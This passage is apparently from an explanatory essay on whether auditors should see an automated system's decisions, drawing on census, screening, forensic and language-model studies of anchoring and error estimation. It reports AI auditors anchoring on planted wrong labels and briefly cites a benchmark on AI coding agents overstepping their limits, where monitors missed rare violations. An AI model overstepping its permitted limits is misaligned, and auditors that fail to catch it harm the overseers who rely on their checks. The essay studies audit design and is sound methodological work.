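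Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, studied parsers, programs that mark which word each word in a sentence depends on, and in what grammatical role. Five students with months of training worked on 360 sentences written by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and another corrected it. Two more students corrected the output of two parsers, Turbo and RBG, one each. The researchers scored both parsers against all three sets of corrected labels. The table gives the share of words for which a parser's analysis matched the labels.

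| Starting point for the corrected labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A student's analysis | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The Turbo parser's measured error rate was 17.7% against labels first drafted by a student, but 10.8% against labels made by editing its own output. The two parsers nearly tied on the student-drafted labels, but each scored clearly better than the other on labels edited from its own output. Each also scored better on labels edited from the other's output than on the student-drafted labels, because the two parsers shared some mistakes and tendencies.

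Automation bias is an unlikely explanation, because the students did not know whether they were correcting a person or a parser. They also couldn't approve an analysis by doing nothing, since they had to delete a mark beside every word they left unchanged. Typing a correction still took more work than deleting a mark, so saving effort may have played a part. But anchoring seems the more likely cause.

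Some of the extra agreement came from errors that the students failed to correct. The fifth student compared the versions where they differed, without knowing the source of each, and preferred the labels of human origin in 57% to 64% of cases. When a student had approved an analysis that only one of the parsers had produced, the fifth student preferred the human version in 74% to 85% of cases. In the more common case, where both parsers had produced the approved analysis, that fell to 52% to 58%. Many of those analyses were probably acceptable alternatives, like the census answers that fit two codes, so leaving them unchanged lowered the measured error rate without hiding an error.

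The same thing happens when people check language models. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 410 paid online annotators. In the main part, annotators read excerpts from New York community conversations about health and Covid vaccination and chose which of 20 themes applied. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4, and a control group saw none.

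The themes chosen by the majority of annotators overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% on average when annotators saw no suggestions, and by between 81% and 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, depending on how the screen presented them. GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and superfluous themes, rose from 0.47 to 0.79. GPT-4's answers were the same in both comparisons, so the whole improvement came from a change in the human labels. Llama 3.1's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79, when annotators saw its suggestions instead.

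Using five annotators per excerpt did not guard against the influence of the suggestions, because all five saw the same ones. When only themes chosen by all five annotators counted, the overlap with GPT-4's themes was 8% without suggestions and 38% with one way of presenting them. Agreement between annotators was therefore a misleading sign of quality, since the shared suggestions could produce it. The annotators also reported more confidence in their work when they had suggestions, though they did not work faster.

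Schroeder and colleagues told one group that the suggestions came from an AI and showed another only the label "Suggested tags". Both groups adopted the suggestions at similar rates. This again points to anchoring more than automation bias, although some people in the second group may have guessed the source. The themes are open to interpretation, so it is unclear how many adopted suggestions were errors and how many were reasonable readings the annotators would not have thought of. Specialists might also have rejected more of the suggestions.

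A visible answer can make labels more accurate if it is usually right. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), Tilman Beck and colleagues randomly divided 21 social science students into three groups and had them classify German tweets by their attitude to government measures against the pandemic. On 60 tweets that experts had already labelled, students without suggestions were right 71% of the time, compared with 91% for students who saw suggestions from a fixed model and 83% for those who saw suggestions from a model that learned from their own labels as they worked.

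The fixed model's suggestions matched the experts' labels on 97% of the 60 tweets, compared with 68% in a separate test, probably because the 60 came from the set that the researchers had used to build it. A student who accepted every suggestion unread would have scored higher than both groups, but on new tweets the group with the fixed model rejected more than a quarter of the model's suggestions.

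Suppose those suggestions had been the decisions under audit, with a true error rate of 3%. The students who did not see them were right 71% of the time, so they would have disagreed with between 26% and 32% of them. The students who saw them were right 91% of the time, so they would have disagreed with between 6% and 12%. Both groups would have overstated the error rate, the blind group by much more. When the auditors are much weaker than the system, anchoring can bring the measured rate closer to the truth by suppressing false alarms, even if it also hides some real errors.

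People who work blind also miss things that a system would have pointed out. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels texts by attributes of the speaker, such as being vegetarian, shows annotators a model's output only after they have recorded their own judgment. An expert later re-examined a set of texts chosen for disagreements. In that set, the annotators had found only about half of the true instances of many attributes, and the model had caught some that they missed. Their miss rate across all texts was probably lower, because their misses would be concentrated in texts chosen this way.

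### AI auditors that see an earlier label

Language models are also sensitive to answers that appear in their prompts. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) repeated the wheel-of-fortune test on six small open models, asking about the membership of the United Nations. A higher number in the prompt usually raised the model's estimate, but the size of the effect varied widely between models. He cautions that a pattern of answers similar to people's does not imply a similar mental process, so "anchoring" in a model describes its output.

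Kapetanovic and colleagues at the communications company Infobip tested an arrangement close to an audit. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, had classified messages from customers' campaigns as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and people had determined the correct labels. The researchers had GPT-4.1 classify 441 of these messages again. Llama's label was wrong for 222 and correct for 219.

For the 222 errors, the researchers compared GPT-4.1's answers with and without the original wrong label in the prompt. For the 219 correctly classified messages, they presented a wrong label as the earlier result. They also tried two additional instructions, one to reason step by step and the other to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision data.

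| Instructions | Errors corrected, no label shown | Errors corrected, wrong label shown | Accuracy on the 219, no label shown | Accuracy on the 219, wrong label planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.6% | 11.3% | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.9% | 22.5% | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Warning to disregard | 29.7% | 22.5% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

Under the standard instructions, showing the earlier, wrong label cut corrections roughly in half. Telling GPT-4.1 only that the message was a revision had no such effect, and it corrected 23.0% of the errors. The prompt with the earlier label also included an attempt number and a different layout, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the label.

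To correct an error, GPT-4.1 had to choose the right class, but an audit that compares labels records a finding whenever the auditor's class differs from the system's. By that measure, GPT-4.1 detected 34.2% of errors without seeing the original label and 18.5% when it saw the label. In the other 65.8% of cases without the label, it repeated the smaller model's exact mistake. Some of that agreement may be chance, since there were only three classes, but much of it probably reflects shared mistakes, which blinding can't remove.

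On the 219 correct messages, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when it saw a planted wrong label. Of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without a label, it switched to the planted one in 17. This drop does not measure the false-alarm rate of ordinary open review, where the auditor of a correct decision sees the correct answer, which should reduce false alarms. It better indicates what happens when a second auditor sees a first auditor's mistaken verdict.

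The warning only partly worked. On the 219 messages the system had classified correctly, the planted label no longer reduced accuracy on average, although the margin of error was about five percentage points either way. On the 222 it had misclassified, showing the wrong label still reduced corrections from 29.7% to 22.5%. The warning also raised corrections when there was no earlier label to disregard, so it evidently changed GPT-4.1's answers in some way besides reducing anchoring. Step-by-step reasoning produced the most corrections without a label, but also the largest drop when the label was shown. It also made GPT-4.1 less accurate on the messages the system had classified correctly.

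Kapetanovic and colleagues used only GPT-4.1 for these classifications. In a separate experiment, they had eight models grade 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5. Some prompts included a randomly chosen earlier score, always below the pass mark of 4. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and three versions of Llama 3. Seven gave lower scores on average when the prompt included the low score and its accompanying revision data. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for the largest Llama. The eighth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no clear change.

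The earlier scores were always low, so they pushed the models towards finding fault. An AI auditor that is shown an earlier unfavourable verdict might therefore have a higher detection rate and a higher false-alarm rate. The researchers tried the warning and step-by-step reasoning on one of the 20 texts with GPT-4.1, and neither reduced the drop in the text's score. All eight models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, and they differed enough that an organisation would have to test its own auditor.

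*Chain-of-Models* (2026) proposes choosing the second model from a different family instead of hiding the first model's work. The second model reads the first one's full reasoning and answer, then makes the final decision. The paper hypothesizes that models from different families have different weaknesses, so the second can resist a misleading cue that led the first to a wrong answer. This could reduce shared mistakes, but the second model also sees a complete argument for the first one's answer, which may anchor its judgment more strongly than a bare label would.

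Skill at answering questions may also be a poor guide to skill at reviewing answers. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) treats the two as separate abilities. Four models each answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions alone, then reviewed the other three models' answers, for 24,000 reviews in all. An organisation that plans to use open review would need to test its AI auditor with the system's answers in view, because a score from answering questions alone doesn't reflect how those answers will influence the auditor.

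## Whether auditors should see the system's decision

The usual argument for blind review runs as follows:

1. Auditors who can see the system's decision catch fewer of its errors.
2. The loss is large enough to matter.
3. Hiding the decision restores the lost detection.
4. The organisation can handle the extra false alarms that blind auditors raise.

Most of the evidence comes from people checking other people's work in census offices, breast screening and forensic laboratories. It gives stronger support to the claim that checkers miss errors when they can see the original decision than to the claim that hiding the decision lets them find those errors cheaply.

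### Auditors who see the decision catch fewer errors

Statistics Sweden had taken open review for granted until results from the US Census Bureau made it doubt the practice. Lyberg describes how researchers tested open review in 1967 on forms from the 1965 census. They counted the errors before and after verification, treating a code as correct if at least two of three skilled coders chose it. An expert decided the cases in which all three differed.

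The skilled coders disagreed about only 5 of 1,152 cases on an easy question, a person's relationship to the head of the household. Verification cut the production coders' errors on that question from 19 to 9, or by 53%. On industry, which takes a three-digit code, it cut errors from 80 to 53, or by 34%. These are net reductions, so if verifiers also changed some correct codes to wrong ones, they caught a larger share of the original errors than these percentages.

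Lyberg warns that counting minority codes as errors probably makes verification look worse than it was, especially on industry, where the skilled coders disagreed more often. The 53% household result is based on only 19 errors, so it is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The study shows that open review left many errors in place, but because it had no blind verifiers, it does not show how many of those errors they would have caught.

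Firearms laboratories have compared blind and non-blind verification, in which a second examiner checks a colleague's conclusion about whether a bullet or cartridge case came from a particular gun. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes the only study of verification in this field. The odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner worked blind. The difference was larger when the first examiner had the higher professional status, which suggests deference. The study used real European cases in which the right answers were unknown, so it is unclear how many of the extra disagreements were caught errors and how many were new ones.

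Breast screening lets researchers compare blind with non-blind review and later learn which women had cancer. Two specialists, called readers, examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests, so the second reader is in much the same position as an auditor. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (2014), a Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, covered 87,487 screens. The programme hid the first reader's decision from the second in alternate months. The researchers followed the women for two years to find the cancers that both readers had missed. The programme detected 83.1% of cancers when second readers worked blind and 75.5% when they did not.

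The programme recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall, so a second reader could add a recall but never cancel one. The gain must therefore have come from cancers in women whom the first reader had not recalled, unless first readers also worked differently in the months when a colleague would see their decisions. Monthly switching between blind and unblinded reading makes other differences between the groups unlikely. This comparison is the best evidence that a visible decision lowers detection, although the original decisions came from a person rather than an automated system.

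### The loss is large enough to matter

The difference of 7.6 percentage points understates the effect on the second readers, because the programme's figures include every cancer that the first readers found. If the first readers found 70% of cancers, the second readers caught 18% of the rest when they could see the first decision and 44% when they could not. These two percentages depend heavily on the assumed 70%, but they correspond to an auditor's detection rate, and the programme's figures do not.

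Whether a loss of that size matters depends on the purpose of the audit. If the organisation wants to correct wrong decisions, every missed error leaves somebody with a wrong decision. Blind reading found 0.9 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, and 0.6 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings.

If the organisation only wants an error rate, missed errors matter less when errors are rare. In the invented sample of 1,000 decisions, the open auditor's six extra misses lower the measured error rate by 0.6 percentage points, which is 30% of the true rate. But the blind auditor's eight extra false alarms have a larger effect, raising the measured rate by 0.8 points.

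### Hiding the decision restores the lost detection

A much larger English study casts doubt on this step. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the screening of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. For 34% of the women, the second reader worked blind, without seeing the first reader's decision. When the readers disagreed, a third reader or a group settled the case. Over three years, the programme's detection rate was 82.4% with blind second readers and 82.6% with the others.

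According to the published counts, the second reading and adjudication together found about 27% of the cancers that the first reader had not detected in the blind group, and about 29% in the other group. Some of these cancers appeared only years later and may not have been visible at screening, which lowers both figures. Even so, the figures show no sign of the gain found in the Netherlands.

English second readers followed their colleagues in only one direction. The table gives the estimated probability that the second reader recalled a woman attending her first screening.

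| First reader's decision | Second reader blind | Second reader could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| No recall | 2.33% | 2.32% |

When both readers recalled a woman, most centres sent her for tests without asking anyone else. Some doubtful cases therefore skipped adjudication because the second reader saw the first reader's recall and agreed with it. The programme recalled 3.96% of women when second readers worked blind and 4.16% when they did not, and a slightly higher share of those recalled in the blind group had cancer (22.1% against 20.6%). Blinding was associated with fewer false alarms in England, whereas it produced more in the Netherlands. The rules for disagreements probably explain the difference, since a disagreement led to another opinion in England but to a recall in the Netherlands.

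The English comparison has a serious weakness, because nobody assigned blinding at random and most centres used only one method. First readers decide before there is a second decision to see, yet they also recalled fewer women when the second reader worked blind (5.09% against 5.35%). That difference of 0.26 percentage points is more than half the second readers' difference of 0.45. First readers may have behaved differently because they knew a colleague would see their decisions, but the centres that used blinding may also have had more experienced staff or served different women. Cooper and colleagues found similar results at the six centres that used both methods, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, the equal detection rates don't prove that blinding has no benefit, because differences between centres could have hidden a real gain.

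Blinding also can't catch errors that auditors would make without seeing the system's decision. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports tests in which examiners compared prints independently. No two examiners wrongly matched the same pair of prints, so a blind second examiner would probably have disputed any such match. But two or more examiners often wrongly declared that the same pair of prints came from different fingers, and a blind check would miss some of those errors.

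### When the system has cleared a case

The English pattern could matter a great deal for audits, because many automated systems clear nearly everything they examine. A moderation system leaves most posts up, and a fraud detector lets most payments through. If the pattern carried over, auditors who saw that the system had cleared a case would be just as likely to spot a problem in it as auditors who had not. They would mainly err by endorsing unjustified flags. English second readers disagreed with about a sixth fewer of the first readers' recalls when they could see them, even though about 85% of the women whom first readers recalled turned out not to have cancer.

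It would be unwise to base an audit's design on this asymmetry, because the Dutch gain came from the same kind of case in which the English study found no effect. The results may differ because disagreeing had different consequences. An English reader who questioned a clearance only triggered a further opinion, while a Dutch reader's disagreement was enough to send the woman for tests. Dutch readers who could see that a colleague had cleared her may have hesitated to overrule that colleague on their own. Neither study tested this explanation, but an auditor's position is more like the Dutch reader's if every "wrong" label counts as a finding.

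An auditor also learns little from seeing a clearance when almost everyone is cleared. Readers in England already knew that their colleagues recalled only about one woman in 20. If a system refuses 40% of benefit claims, a visible approval is much more informative and could sway the auditor more.

To blind auditors to flags, the organisation has to hide the system's decision on cleared cases as well as flagged ones. If it hid only the flags, a blank field in a mixed sample would reveal that the system had flagged the case.

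### The organisation can handle the extra false alarms

Blind auditors can raise many false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues studied 99,013 Dutch screens with blind second readers. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer.

In effect, the second readers carried out a blind audit of the 96,085 women whom the first readers had cleared. Counting each of their recalls as an error would give the first readers an error rate of 0.64%. Follow-up confirmed a cancer in only 0.085% of these women, so the measured rate would be more than seven times the confirmed rate. Cancers that both readers missed would narrow the gap somewhat. A recall is a request for tests, not a diagnosis, so a second reader who recalls a healthy woman hasn't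 necessarily made a mistake. But an audit that treated every disagreement as an error would count that recall as an error by the first reader.

A screening programme can test the women it recalls to find out which recalls were justified. *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral* reports that the southern Dutch programme made blind reading standard in 2015, so the programme evidently considered the extra tests worthwhile. In the earlier comparison, blind reading had led to 4.4 more recalls and 0.9 more cancers found per 1,000 women.

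An audit of benefit decisions or content removals has no equivalent of a biopsy, so the organisation usually needs another opinion, which can also be wrong. Cooper and colleagues describe a follow-up to the Dutch comparison in which a third reader retrospectively settled the disagreements. The detection rate would have fallen to 76% with blind second readers and 72.7% with open ones. Adjudication would have removed more than half of blinding's advantage in detection, but also many false alarms.

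A more selective second review may miss fewer cancers. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues considered only disagreements over abnormalities that aroused little suspicion. Settling these disagreements lowered the recall rate without lowering the detection rate. This helps a screening programme trying to spare women unnecessary tests, but an audit that re-examines only some of its labels introduces a new bias into its error rate.

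The organisation can instead leave the labels alone and correct the estimate, provided it knows the auditor's two rates well. Suppose the hypothetical blind auditor's false-alarm rate is 1%, but the organisation believes it is 1.5%. The corrected error rate would then be about 1.4% instead of the true 2%. The organisation can therefore correct for the extra false alarms only if someone has measured the false-alarm rate quite precisely.

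### What open review offers

Open review is usually cheaper and faster. Lyberg writes that in census work it is quick, disrupts production little and takes little clerical effort. Even so, verification in the 1965 census cost more than 20% as much as the coding. Independent verification cost more and took longer, so supervisors tended to be late in noticing that a coder's work was getting worse. Such a delay could be just as damaging with an automated system, because a faulty update can affect thousands of decisions before the audit results arrive.

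Showing auditors the system's decision may not save time, though. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions. Those who saw suggestions also had to rate them, which accounts for some of the extra time. But a person who reads both the case and the system's answer has more to read, and saves time only by thinking less about the case or finding the relevant evidence sooner.

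Open review can also prevent errors by auditors who are weaker than the system. The German students who classified tweets were more accurate when they saw a good model's suggestions. But auditors' own ability is a poor predictor of how much they benefit. In *Who Should Verify?*, two language models each answered 803 of the same 1,000 questions correctly by themselves. They then reviewed the answers of a third model, which had got 786 right. Haiku-4-5 replaced 122 of the correct answers with wrong ones, a false-alarm rate of 15.5%, while GPT-5.4-mini replaced 66, or 8.4%. They corrected nearly the same number of errors, 98 and 93.

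The system's reasons may point an auditor to evidence they would otherwise miss. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators did not recognise the Italian remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, but a language model did. Less experienced auditors may also learn from seeing a better colleague's answer. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied a Scottish programme in which second readers began blind but could choose to look at the first opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves. The study found no harm to cancer detection and suggests that newly qualified readers might start as second readers who can see the first opinion. But it had only 11 readers and no record of who had looked, so it could easily have missed some harm.

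Reviewers do not always defer to a system's decision after seeing it. In *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a test for AI tools that look for private information in documents, reviewers judged each document blind, then saw the verdicts and reasons of a panel of AI models and could revise their judgments. Their final judgments differed from the panel's 809 times, and in 802 of these the reviewer was stricter. But every reviewer eventually saw the panel's verdicts, so there is no way to tell how many other judgments the panel changed. Committing to an answer first may also have made the reviewers harder to sway.

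Scurich and Albright see no legitimate reason for open verification in forensic science. They object mainly that it creates a false impression of independent support. In a 2023 proficiency test, examiners wrongly matched bullets to a gun in about 19% of the harder comparisons. One examiner who made this mistake had asked a colleague to verify the conclusion. The colleague already knew the conclusion and agreed without further discussion. The objection is hard to answer when a laboratory presents the second opinion as corroboration, but it is weaker against an audit that has measured how many errors its auditors miss when they see the system's decision.

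### The 1,000 decisions under both designs

Whether blind or open auditing gives the more accurate error rate depends on the system, even when the auditors' own rates don't change. In this invented example, the blind auditor still has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the open auditor still has a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 0.2%.

| True error rate | Measured by the blind auditor | Measured by the open auditor |
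|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| 4% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 5.2% |

The open auditor's estimate is closer to the true error rate when that rate is below about 1.7%, and the blind auditor's is closer when it is above. An organisation can't use this threshold to choose a design, because it would need to know the true error rate first. Neither estimate is reliable without correction.

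Blind review tracks changes in the true error rate more closely. If that rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the blind auditor's figure rises by 1.6 percentage points and the open auditor's by 1.0. Correcting the figures for auditor error can make up for this difference. If the organisation knew both auditors' error rates exactly, the corrected estimates from 1,000 decisions would have almost the same standard error, about 0.6 percentage points for the blind auditor and 0.7 for the open one.

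In practice, the organisation has to estimate those rates, and an open auditor's rates may be less stable because they depend partly on how convincing the system's answers look. An update that makes the system's explanations more fluent could lower the detection rate even if the auditor and the cases stay the same. A blind auditor never sees the explanations, but their detection rate can still change if the new version makes different kinds of errors.

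Blind and open review also differ in what the organisation can do with individual findings. If it reversed every decision labelled "wrong" without checking further, and the true error rate were 2%, blind review of 1,000 decisions would correct six more errors than open review but also reverse about eight more correct decisions.

### Conditions that favour each design

Blind review suits decisions with a short list of possible answers, of which usually only one is acceptable. It is most valuable when the organisation wants to find errors, or to compare systems without favouring the one whose answers the auditors saw. The auditors need to be good enough at the task that their own mistakes don't obscure the system's, or the organisation needs a dependable way to correct for those mistakes. Decisions that accuse or penalise people deserve particular care, because even the English study, which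 found no gain in detection, showed readers endorsing a colleague's suspicion when they could see it.

Open review is the practical choice for generated text and for judging whether a decision is defensible. It can also be the better choice when the auditors are much weaker than the system, or when a quick warning of a new fault matters more than an exact error rate. Unless errors are very rare, the organisation should expect the uncorrected error rate from open review to be too low.

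An organisation that prefers open review because it costs less could still hide the system's decision from auditors for a randomly chosen part of the audit sample. If findings are much more common in the blind part, seeing the decision is influencing the auditors' labels. Cases with known answers would then show whether the extra findings are real errors that auditors miss when they see the decision or false alarms that they avoid.

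## What two reviews of the same case can show

An organisation that has no cases with known answers can still learn something about its auditors through double review, by having two of them label the same case. How much it learns depends on whether the auditors make mistakes independently. This means that the second auditor is just as likely to catch an error the first missed as one the first caught, and that their false alarms are also unrelated. Their labels will always be related, even if their mistakes are independent, because both auditors respond to the same real errors in the decisions.

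Suppose a second blind auditor reviews the invented sample of 1,000 decisions. This auditor has the same 80% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate as the first, and errs independently of the first. The organisation then has to decide which labels count as findings.

| What counts as a finding | Wrong decisions found, of 20 | Correct decisions flagged, of 980 | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
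| One auditor says "wrong" | 16.0 | 9.8 | 2.6% |
| Either of two says "wrong" | 19.2 | 19.5 | 3.9% |
| Both of two say "wrong" | 12.8 | 0.1 | 1.3% |
| At least two of three say "wrong" | 17.9 | 0.3 | 1.8% |

If a case counts as an error when either auditor flags it, the audit catches three more errors, but the second auditor also adds about ten false alarms, so the measured rate moves further from the true 2%. A majority vote of three auditors comes closest to the true rate, but only if the auditors are independent.

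### Agreement when errors are rare

The simplest statistic for double review is the percentage of cases that both auditors label the same way. The two blind auditors agree on 97.4% of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, they both say "correct" about 961 times and "wrong" about 13 times, and they differ on the other 26. But two people who each flagged 2.6% of the decisions at random would agree on 95%.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond that chance level:

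kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the two blind auditors, kappa is (97.42 − 94.97) ÷ (100 − 94.97), or about 0.49.

Kappa can vary widely at the same level of raw agreement. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives three examples in which two raters agree on 90 of 100 cases. Kappa is 0.74 in one, 0.44 in another and −0.05 in the third, where the raters never both choose the rarer label for the same case.

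*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether AI coding agents overstep their limits, had a similar result. Kappa between an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and human annotators was 0.85 for violations involving file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two other kinds. The paper attributes the low values mostly to the rarity of those violations. That is fair, but when two raters each flag only a few of many cases, kappa is negative only if they flag none of the same ones. High raw agreement was therefore no evidence that the judge could recognise the rare violations.

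Kappa also changes with the true error rate, even if the auditors don't. If 20% of the system's decisions were wrong, the two blind auditors would agree less often, on 92% of cases, but their kappa would rise to 0.71. If 0.5% were wrong, they would agree on 97.9% of cases, but their kappa would be only 0.23. So an organisation can't use kappa to compare auditors who check systems with different error rates. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* adds that kappa's model of chance unrealistically assumes that raters always guess.

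A more basic problem, raised in *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), is that agreement statistics measure whether raters are consistent with each other, not whether they are right. Two auditors who misread a rule in the same way will agree on every case it affects.

Reporting agreement separately for each label is more informative, and Shankar and Bangdiwala also describe this remedy. The two blind auditors agree on 98.7% of their "correct" labels but only 50% of their "wrong" ones, so each confirms half of the errors the other reports.

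Low agreement can also help locate an unclear rule. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (Yang, Smart and Theron, 2023) illustrates this with invented data on three reviewers who answer the same questions about 1,528 products. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, is 0.65 on one question and 0.09 on another. Since the same people answered both, a gap that large suggests a fault in the second question.

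### Estimating the errors that both auditors missed

One auditor's findings can't show how many errors that auditor missed. Gadrich and Katriel (2017) explain in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* that a single inspector's count depends only on the defect rate multiplied by the detection rate. An auditor who finds 16 real errors may have caught 80% of 20 errors or 40% of 40.

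A second, independent auditor makes it possible to tell these apart. Suppose the first auditor finds 16 real errors and the second finds 15, with 12 found by both.

1. The second auditor caught 12 of the first auditor's 16 errors, or 75%.
2. If the auditors are independent, the second also caught about 75% of all the errors in the sample.
3. The second auditor's 15 errors are therefore about 75% of the total, which makes the total 20.

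In general:

estimated errors = first auditor's errors × second auditor's errors ÷ errors found by both

The estimated total here is 16 × 15 ÷ 12 = 20 errors. The auditors found 19 different errors between them, so there is probably one that both missed. The first auditor found 12 of the 15 errors that the second found, which gives the first a detection rate of 80%.

Ecologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have tags. With so few errors, the result is sensitive to chance. One more shared error would lower the estimate to 18.5, and one fewer would raise it to 21.8.

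Gadrich and Katriel also show how to estimate the number of defects without matching individual ones, when each item can contain several. This could help with generated text, where two auditors may describe the same mistake differently. Their simplest version multiplies the two inspectors' average counts and divides by the covariance, which measures how far the counts rise and fall together from item to item. It needs a lot of data. In simulations with an average of 10 defects per item and detection rates of 40% and 70%, the estimate had a standard deviation of 2.5 with 100 items and 1.0 with 500. The method also assumes that defects occur at the same underlying rate in every item, so the estimate will be too low if some texts are much more error-prone than others.

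### Why the overlap estimate is often too low

If the two auditors had both found 14 of the errors instead of 12, the estimate would fall to 16 × 15 ÷ 14, or about 17. They would have found 17 different errors between them, so the organisation would conclude that they had missed almost none, when they had missed three. Both auditors' estimated detection rates would also rise, although neither had found more errors.

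The extra overlap could come from either direct or indirect dependence, which *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* (Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes for disease registers. Epidemiologists compare these registers in the same way to estimate how many cases go unreported. Direct dependence arises when one register refers cases to another or, in an audit, when the second auditor sees the first one's verdict. Hiding that verdict removes direct dependence but not indirect dependence, which arises when some cases are harder to detect than others, so that both registers, or both auditors, tend to miss the same ones.

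Errors that neither auditor can recognise don't affect the estimate. Suppose again that 8 of the 20 errors come from a rule that the auditors misread in the same way as the system, and that each auditor independently catches 95% of the other 12. The estimate will be about 12, however carefully the organisation keeps the auditors apart.

The estimate can also be too high. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of Norwegian registers, notes that this happens when a case in one source is less likely to be in the other. It might happen with two auditors if one specialises in income rules and the other in residence rules.

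Two reviews alone can't show whether the auditors are independent. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, checking for dependence between sources always takes at least one more source, which in an audit would be a third reviewer. Even three may not be enough. Braeye and colleagues simulated populations of 5,000 patients and three surveillance systems with various kinds of dependence, and each of the five estimation methods they tried was biased in at least one scenario. In the most complicated scenario, the better methods came within 20% to 30% of the true number. They still recommend the approach when the dependence is fairly simple and the analyst accounts for it, though they note that earlier reviews called its use in epidemiology an "act of faith".

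### Removing false alarms first

The calculation above used only real errors. Suppose each auditor also raises 10 false alarms, with no decision falsely flagged by both. The first auditor then has 26 findings and the second 25, still with 12 in common, and the formula gives 54 errors instead of 20. Independent false alarms rarely coincide, so they affect the estimate as if they were real errors that one auditor found and the other missed, and both auditors appear to miss many errors.

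*Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* (McBurney, Kwong and colleagues, 2023) found an effect of this size in real data. The researchers compared case reports, laboratory results and health administrative records to estimate how many people had whooping cough. When they checked the episodes that appeared only as a doctor's billing code, 91% were false. Removing that share reduced their estimate for people aged one and over from 132,528 cases to 20,490.

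An organisation therefore has to establish which findings are real before using the formula. In the example, an adjudicator, who can also be wrong, would have to examine 39 decisions.

### What a second reader added in 99,013 screens

In the Dutch study by Coolen and colleagues, a second radiologist read each screen blind, and these second readers added 612 recalls to those of the first readers. Of the extra recalls, 82 led to a cancer diagnosis, which raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens. The other 530 were of women without cancer, which raised false positives from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000. Only 13% of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 21% of the first readers' recalls.

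The second readers' extra recalls were less clear-cut. About 75% of them fell into the category that calls for more tests but carries a fairly low suspicion of cancer, compared with 62% of the first readers' recalls. The extra invasive cancers were also more often low-grade. One would expect this if some cases are harder than others, and it makes the overlap estimate doubtful.

A rough calculation shows how far off the formula could be. All the readers came from the same team of 13 radiologists, so the second readers might have found 616 cancers, as the first did. If so, both would have found 534 of the same cancers, and the formula would estimate 711 cancers overall. Since the two readers together found 698, they would appear to have missed only 13. But 162 cancers came to light between screenings over the next two years. Many of these may not have been misses, because they may have been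 invisible or absent at the time of the screen. Still, a supervising radiologist re-examined some of the women both readers had cleared, because the person taking the images had been concerned. The radiologist recalled 22 and found six more cancers.

### When the majority is wrong

Census offices that used independent verification could accept the code chosen by the majority of coders. The 1960 US census did this with three coders, as Lyberg describes. In 1970, the US and Swedish censuses brought in a third coder only when the first two disagreed, which saved money without changing the outcome because a third coder can't outvote two who agree.

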